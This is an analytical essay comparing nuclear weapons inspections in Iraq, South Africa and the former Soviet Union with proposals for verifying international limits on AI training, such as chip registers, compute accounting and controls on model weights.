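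The magnets proved that Iraq was enriching uranium, but not that it wanted a weapon, which Iraq denied all through the summer of 1991. Papers that inspectors seized in September proved that it did want one. One progress report described work on two parts of a bomb that reactors do not need: an initiator, which releases neutrons at the right instant to start a chain reaction, and the explosives that squeeze the core. The papers also tied this work to Al Atheer, which Iraq had presented as a materials science centre. By late October, Iraq had admitted that the site was for weapons work.

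Seeing Al Atheer in person had not been enough to identify it as a bomb site. Kay recalls that an inspector from an American weapons laboratory walked around it for a few hours and told him it couldn't be one, because the rooms did not meet American workplace safety standards.

The less dramatic papers took longer to become useful. Kelley describes how inspectors traced Iraq's foreign suppliers through tens of thousands of pages of telexes, tenders and purchase orders, mostly in English. Translating the Arabic was slow, and according to the Wisconsin Project, only about 15 per cent of the documents inspectors had collected had been translated by early 1993.

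### Hussein Kamel and Scott Ritter

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run the weapons programmes and probably much of the obstruction. When UNSCOM came to interview him in Jordan in August 1995, he ordered its interpreter out of the room, saying, "He works for me!" His defection was valuable partly because Iraq reacted by blaming him for everything that had gone wrong and handing over a large batch of documents it had been withholding. He is often credited with exposing Iraq's biological weapons too, but The Nation's *Whistleblower's Trill on Iraq*, a review of the inspector Scott Ritter's memoir, says that UNSCOM's scientists had already proved the weapons existed. Kamel returned to Baghdad in February 1996 and was dead by the end of the month.

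Kamel and his entourage also described the secret police units that moved and hid evidence. Ritter, a former Marine intelligence officer, used this information to devise a new method of inspection. UNSCOM usually compared what Iraq declared with what inspectors could find or account for. Ritter considered that hopeless and proposed inspecting the concealment system itself. A team would arrive at a security building, prompting the guards to start their protective routine, and UNSCOM would track the response with spy planes and hidden radio receivers. With luck, it would catch a convoy on the road.

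*The Nation*'s reviewer, who knew Ritter, thought the method infuriated the Iraqis and produced little except more places to inspect. Ritter argued that it was about to work when Washington lost its nerve. He had a precedent, since the interpreters had found the magnets by watching Iraq react to inspectors.

In 1991, however, Iraq had magnets to move. By the late 1990s its nuclear programme was gone, and when the IAEA returned in 2002 it found that nothing significant had restarted. The units Ritter was provoking had spent some two decades learning to protect Saddam, and they would have reacted to foreigners at the gate whether or not there was a weapon inside. Ritter's method could show that Iraq was hiding something, but it could not reliably tell whether that was a bomb programme or Saddam's living quarters. His critics were right that it could go on generating suspicion indefinitely.

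### The Additional Protocol

The more durable lesson policymakers drew from the magnets was that the older safeguards, designed around declared sites, could miss undeclared ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews past nuclear inspections and finds that this happened repeatedly. He credits the Iraqi case in particular with pushing governments to strengthen the safeguards. The main result was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997 and that each state can choose to sign.

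Its terms closely match what went wrong at Tuwaitha. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site, report its uranium mines and its research on the fuel cycle, and say whether anyone in the country makes certain enrichment equipment, including electromagnetic separators. Inspectors can take environmental samples and, if they are already at a nuclear site, can ask to see any building there at two hours' notice. The IAEA now also accepts tips from intelligence agencies.

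Baker reports that safeguards with an Additional Protocol have had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but the count would not include a secret plant that inspectors missed, and there have been only a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear inspection systems. By 2012 the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, but Kelley writes that some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul two years later.

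### The same evidence for AI

Baker's study was an early attempt to apply this experience to AI. He considered only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, and relied mainly on checks built into the chips. He concluded that if governments first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing what was on them, and set up a modest inspection system that they could expand later, the remaining difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed.

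Two longer reports followed in 2025, one from RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and one led from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The RAND report divides the job much as the IAEA had to after 1991: check that the declared uses of chips are what the owner says, then check that there are no undeclared uses. Set beside the evidence from Iraq, the proposed methods line up like this:

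| Evidence in Iraq | Counterpart for AI | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs of Tarmiya and the magnets | Satellite images and power data | That a large computing site exists, and roughly how large |
| Suppliers' telexes and purchase orders | Chip supply records | Who bought the chips, and how many |
| Measurements of declared uranium | On-site checks of declared workloads | Whether the chips did what the owner reported |
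| The engineer who fled in 1991; Hussein Kamel | Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Hidden sites, and what the work was for |

Satellite images would show inspectors where to look, as they did in 1991. The 150 megawatts at Tarmiya would run a data centre with roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a building of that kind is easy to recognise. But satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues say that a state watching from outside can learn in broad terms about another's investment in chips and power, but little about the computations. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement.

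Verification relies more on on-site checks. Baker and colleagues describe devices that copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Other sensors would measure a data centre's power use, so inspectors could estimate how much computing took place and check whether the declared jobs account for it. Inspectors could also have part of a declared training run repeated on a computer both sides trust, to see whether it gives the same result. The analysis would run on secured machines, so the inspecting country would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the code. If that worked, it would ease the companies' fear of losing their secrets to inspectors.

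Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified if they came into force today, but could be after about five years of serious effort, which would mean 2030 even if governments had begun when the report appeared. Baker and colleagues say states could "eventually" become confident, but expect the technical layers to remain unreliable against a determined state until research has advanced much further.

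Human sources could be used sooner. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification, and think these could give some assurance with little preparation. Iraq partly supports this, since an engineer's testimony explained the magnets when photographs could not. But the engineer talked after Iraq had lost the war. Some 27,000 people worked on the Iraqi programme, yet the tip about Tarmiya that reached the outside world before the war was low-grade, and the experts didn't believe it. A scheme that relies on staff to speak up in peacetime has to give them somewhere safe to go, because a government may punish those who return, as Kamel's killing shows.

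### Tubes

Inspectors in Iraq had a great advantage over anyone who inspects AI. Enriched uranium is physically different from natural uranium, and a laboratory can tell them apart from a speck of dust. But training a forbidden model doesn't change the chip it runs on. The next day the chip can go back to answering customers' questions, and the owner may truthfully say that is its purpose.

Most equipment in a bomb programme is ambiguous in the same way. In late 1992 the IAEA's list of sensitive equipment in Iraq had 690 items, only 84 of which had direct uses in nuclear weapons. The most damaging mistake of this kind came ten years later, when the American government presented aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy as parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, or ISIS (2003), the tubes became central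 to the claim that Iraq was a growing nuclear threat. The tubes were for artillery rockets, and evidence from inspections and from interviews after the invasion showed that Iraq had not planned to use them in centrifuges.

There was some reason to think the tubes were for centrifuges, since Iraq had imported hundreds of tons of aluminium tubing for that purpose before 1991. In that earlier case, though, inspectors had also found machines with special fittings for making centrifuge rotors, which removed most doubt about what the tubing was for. In 2002 the only evidence was the tubes themselves and the fact that Iraq had imported such tubing before.

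The claim that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger rested on forged documents, as the IAEA told the Security Council shortly before the invasion. This claim had also seemed plausible because of Iraq's past conduct, since it had bought uranium from Niger in 1981.

A good record did not protect anyone from error. In 1991, as Kay remembers it, the IAEA lawyer Mohamed ElBaradei told a room of inspectors that Iraq had no enrichment programme and that he knew this because the Iraqis were his friends, although Kay had just photographed the magnets. In September 2002 Kay told the BBC that the tubes meant Iraq was "going for a large scale program", while ElBaradei, by then head of the IAEA, was about to send inspectors who would find no such programme. Inspectors corrected the mistake about the tubes by gaining access to the people and papers that could explain them. Likewise, a warehouse full of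 chips would justify a visit, but inspectors would need records of what the chips had run before concluding what it was for.

### When running a model is the research

Baker's focus on training was reasonable in 2023, because training was the step that needed thousands of chips in one place and produced dangerous new models. The FLOP limits in MIRI's draft agreement also apply to training. Since then, running existing models has become a way of doing research. Live Science (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A single agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work. An inspector looking only for training runs could have been in the data centre the whole time and found nothing to report.

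A mathematical proof is harmless, but agents can also work on better ways to build AI, and an agreement meant to slow AI down would have to cover that work. Both of the 2025 reports deal with the use of models as well as their training, but Baker and colleagues set out to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, much longer than 88 hours. Sensors in a monitored data centre would still register an 88-hour run. Writing the rule is harder, because 10,000 agents proving a theorem and 10,000 agents designing a stronger model might use the same chips and the same amount of electricity. An inspector, or a program that both sides trusted, would have to examine the agents' work to tell the two apart.

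## Accounting for weapons, material and people after disarmament

Once a government admits to a weapons programme and agrees to end it, inspectors have to work out whether it has given up everything. They mostly do this by estimating how much material the country ever made or bought, subtracting what it used up or exported, and comparing the result with what is in storage. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It may come from a hidden stockpile, a badly calibrated scale or uranium stuck in a pipe, and the calculation alone doesn't show which.

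### South Africa

President F. W. de Klerk decided in November 1989 to end South Africa's bomb programme and gave the written order in February 1990, according to South African History Online. Engineers secretly took apart seven devices, reshaped the uranium and destroyed most of the records. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and soon declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The treaty did not oblige it to say what the uranium had been for. Forden (2018) recounts in *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* that the inspectors had suspicions but kept quiet. In March 1993 de Klerk announced that the country had built bombs but no longer had any. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had delayed this admission partly because it feared inspections like those in Iraq.

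South Africa then invited the IAEA to check. Kelley, the agency's only bomb engineer with a security clearance, investigated the weapons, a job that took about 30 person-days in the field. Accounting for the uranium took far longer. South Africa had enriched it by an unusual aerodynamic process unfamiliar to the inspectors, and an unexpectedly large amount had stayed inside the equipment. The inspectors gave up on accounting for all the uranium in the country and concentrated on the plant that had made the bomb material. They worked out its output from the operators' daily logs and examined the surviving fragments of the bombs' non-nuclear parts. They concluded that the plant had made about as much highly enriched uranium as the declared weapons programme implied.

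Daily logs are good evidence because they are hard to fake. Forden points out that physics and engineering link the parts of a weapons programme, so a forger would have to make a great many numbers agree. He calls such agreement a "technically coherent picture", which inspectors accept after looking for contradictions and finding no serious ones.

Some uncertainty about South Africa's program remained for years. The IAEA finished checking the country's original declaration in 1995 but did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. According to Kelley, measuring some of the waste took until 2012, two years after that conclusion. South Africa had also refused to take questions about its foreign suppliers, so part of its account went unchecked. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the exact size of the uranium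 stock had never been made public.

The IAEA kept poor records of its own. It lost its files on the daily work in South Africa in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them.

### Iraq

Iraq also destroyed weapons before inspectors could count them, but few governments gave it the benefit of the doubt. In early July 1991 Hussein Kamel ordered his staff to get rid of chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related equipment. Iraq later explained that these items would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), but the process continued for another twelve years.

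Iraq said it had destroyed most of the paperwork too, so UNSCOM had great trouble establishing how much chemical and biological agent and missile fuel Iraq had disposed of, and when. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that South Africa kept after destroying its bombs, but nerve agent poured into a pit is much harder to measure.

By March 2003 UNMOVIC had built a database of about a million entries and listed about 100 unresolved issues, grouped into 29 clusters. For each cluster it wrote down what Iraq could do to resolve the issues, so that nobody could later demand more. Blix had told the Security Council in January that Iraq's records did not account for 6,500 chemical bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. There were also signs that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared, and UNMOVIC had information that conflicted with Iraq's account of the nerve agent VX.

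Iraq's declaration of December 2002 ran to 11,807 pages, but Blix complained in a speech that it contained no new documentary evidence (CNN, 2003). Iraqi officials argued that they should be presumed innocent. Blix answered, in a report printed by The Independent, that he was not presuming Iraq had banned items, but he still wanted evidence to settle the question. His request was fair, given that the government had lied for years, but Iraq might have been unable to meet it because it could not produce records it had burned.

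Iraq did more in the last weeks of the inspections. UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003) reported that Iraq had destroyed 16 Al Samoud 2 missiles since the beginning of March and would soon propose a way to estimate how much VX and anthrax it had disposed of. Iraqis were also excavating a site where they said they had destroyed weapons in 1991. The inspectors had to leave about two weeks later.

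The nuclear accounting was much more complete. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA had removed all the known bomb material and reported in February 1999 that it saw no sign of any significant amount left, though it could not be absolutely certain.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with powers that UN inspectors never had, including jailing and questioning scientists. It found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles, and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, as Iraq had said. Forden quotes the group's finding that "aggressive UN inspections" had forced Saddam to admit the nuclear programme and to destroy or surrender its parts. But the group could not document that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agent. If investigators backed by an occupying army could not document this, Iraq probably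 could not have done so either, however willing it was.

Kelley's first lesson from these cases is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have had time to analyse it. South Africa also destroyed evidence too early but escaped the consequences, partly because of the uranium and the plant logs, and partly because other governments trusted it.

### The Soviet Union

Nobody tried to draw up a complete account for the Soviet Union. Kelley notes that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their weapons without systematic international verification. American officials worried more that someone would steal a warhead or sell some uranium than that a new government would cheat. The programme that Nunn set up with Senator Richard Lugar therefore paid to secure whatever it could find.

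Its best-known success was Operation Sapphire in 1994, which Rhodes also recounts. According to Woolf, the United States removed 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for more than twenty bombs. The material had been poorly guarded, and there were rumours that Iran wanted it. American officials flew it out covertly and met no criticism. A year earlier, the team in Iraq had struggled to find somewhere to send the country's enriched uranium because environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing "nuclear waste".

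Removing 581 kilograms makes the world safer even if nobody knows how much there was at first. But it doesn't show that none is left, and the United States kept paying for the search long afterward. It was still spending more than $1 billion a year on this sort of work when Woolf reviewed Rhodes's book.

Some of the money went to the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 and gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to another country. MIRI's draft agreement on AI would ban some kinds of AI research, and Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for tracking where researchers work and for offering them incentives as well as penalties. Under the draft, officials would also interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around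 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

Five thousand researchers are few enough to keep track of, but paying them not to do their old jobs would cost more than paying Soviet physicists did. At $500,000 each, the low end of what Andersson Sundén and colleagues say a senior AI engineer earns, the total would be $2.5 billion a year. Governments could afford that, given what companies spend on data centres.

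Forden warns against using such schemes as a substitute for inspection. Some analysts have proposed that, if North Korea disarmed, Western scientists could work beside its weapons scientists instead of verifying the programme's history. Forden replies that every day of such work would count as an endorsement of the country's cooperation, without any evidence that it had no secret plant. The same risk applies to AI researchers, since a government could employ its known experts at an approved institute and staff a secret project with people nobody had heard of.

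### Counting chips

AI chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because they are scarce, physical and necessary. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to hand over a register of every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The register would list locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. The country would update it every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead.

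A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had watched and certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues do not connect this rule to Iraq, but it would prevent the mistake Iraq made in the summer of 1991. Without the rule, a country with missing chips could claim it had thrown them away after they burned out.

Inspectors would then check the register by going into data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed. MIRI's *Summary* compares these visits to those under START, the treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and suggests that they could begin almost immediately with current technology.

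Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a record of every job, inspectors verify as many of the jobs as they can, and the owner then shows that the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This resembles the work on South Africa's plant logs. Compute accounting would be hardest for the years before an agreement, when nobody was keeping records for inspectors, although companies that rent out chips presumably have billing records.

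### A register that is 1% short

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a country owns chips equal to 100,000 H100s and its register is 1% short. That leaves 1,000 chips that nobody is watching. The draft counts an H100 as performing 990 trillion operations a second. If the hidden chips do useful work 40% of the time, together they perform:

1,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^17 operations a second

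At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, the hidden chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Scher and colleagues, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, get 11.7 days for the same number of chips. They also set a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, and the hidden chips would reach it in three days.

| Hidden chips | Days to 10^23 FLOP | Days to 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
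|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 | 29 | Unclear |
| 100 | 29 | 292 | Possibly quite difficult |

A perfect register would not solve the problem if the records of use had a gap of the same size. In a month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors cannot verify 1% of them, the owner could misuse 720,000 chip-hours, as many as 1,000 hidden chips would provide in a month.

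The limit is deliberately low, and several models exceeded it in 2025. The 1,000 hidden chips could break the agreement within a month, but a run a hundred times larger would take them eight years, so they could not produce a frontier model through computing power alone. The chips would become more dangerous if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which is why they want to restrict research as well as chips.

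The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for decades. It defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the agency cannot rule out a loss of 8 kilograms. It can't do much about this through accounting alone, so it adds cameras and seals.

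Chips are easier to account for than enriched uranium in one respect, because they come in whole units. The count should match the register exactly, and the owner would have to explain every missing serial number. Chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas a hidden kilogram of enriched uranium will still be dangerous in a thousand years.

It is hard to know how many chips the register should contain. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. With that much doubt about the starting figure, a register that was only 1% short would be a very good result. Slow detection is also a problem. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of bomb-ready material within about a month, but 1,000 hidden chips could complete three forbidden runs between updates of the register.

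### Things that leave nothing behind

An agreement would have to control model weights as well as chips. Training produces the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Copying leaves the original intact, and deleting a copy leaves no material to weigh. A company could therefore erase a model in front of inspectors while keeping a second copy on a hard drive in someone's desk, and material accounting would show no discrepancy.

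Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem in a milder form. South Africa said it had destroyed its bomb drawings and computer software as well as the hardware, according to *South Africa* (2023), an archived bulletin from the time of the inspections. Nobody could prove that no copy survived, but this mattered little because the bombs were a very simple type and a drawing is harmless without uranium. In Iraq, the records that surfaced after Kamel's defection included CDs from the group that had worked on the weapon itself.

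A lack of chips would limit, but not eliminate, the harm a large stolen model could do, much as a lack of uranium limits the use of a weapon drawing. Anyone who wanted to train the model further, or run thousands of copies of it as a research team, would need many chips, and inspectors could look for those. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a few secure data centres and watching those closely.

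But running one copy takes much less hardware than training did. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about four times the draft's limit, has 671 billion weights and takes up about 700 gigabytes in its published form. So a small business could legally run, unmonitored, a model that nobody would be allowed to train again. Scher and colleagues accept this, since the weights of many such models are already public. They think governments could prevent large modifications to these models but not their use.

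Algorithms are even harder to account for, because someone can write down a better training method in a few pages or remember it. Counting chips can limit what people do with a method or a model in the future, but it can't show that they have forgotten the method or deleted every copy of the model.

### Three inspections or seven

No accounting system will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, illustrates this with the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government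 could accept and did not come from the science.

The science did matter, because a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and experts could estimate how difficult that would be. Opponents of a test ban assumed the best case for a cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to refuse. Supporters stressed how hard it was to hide a test and what would happen to a country that got caught.

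Daley expects the same dispute over how large a secret AI training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon, if training is limited. Speed matters more than it did with nuclear tests. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after somebody has copied the model, he writes, they have provided "information, not a warning".

The 1,000 missing chips would divide governments in the same way. A government that mainly feared falling behind a rival might not worry about them, since they could not produce a frontier model in any reasonable time. A government that believed a single mistake could kill everyone would want them found, and might accept far more intrusive inspections. Better counting would reduce the number of missing chips, but each government would still have to decide how many it could accept.

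The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty never agreed on a number of on-site inspections. They banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for starting with the largest groups of chips and working down, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for nearly thirty years after signing it.
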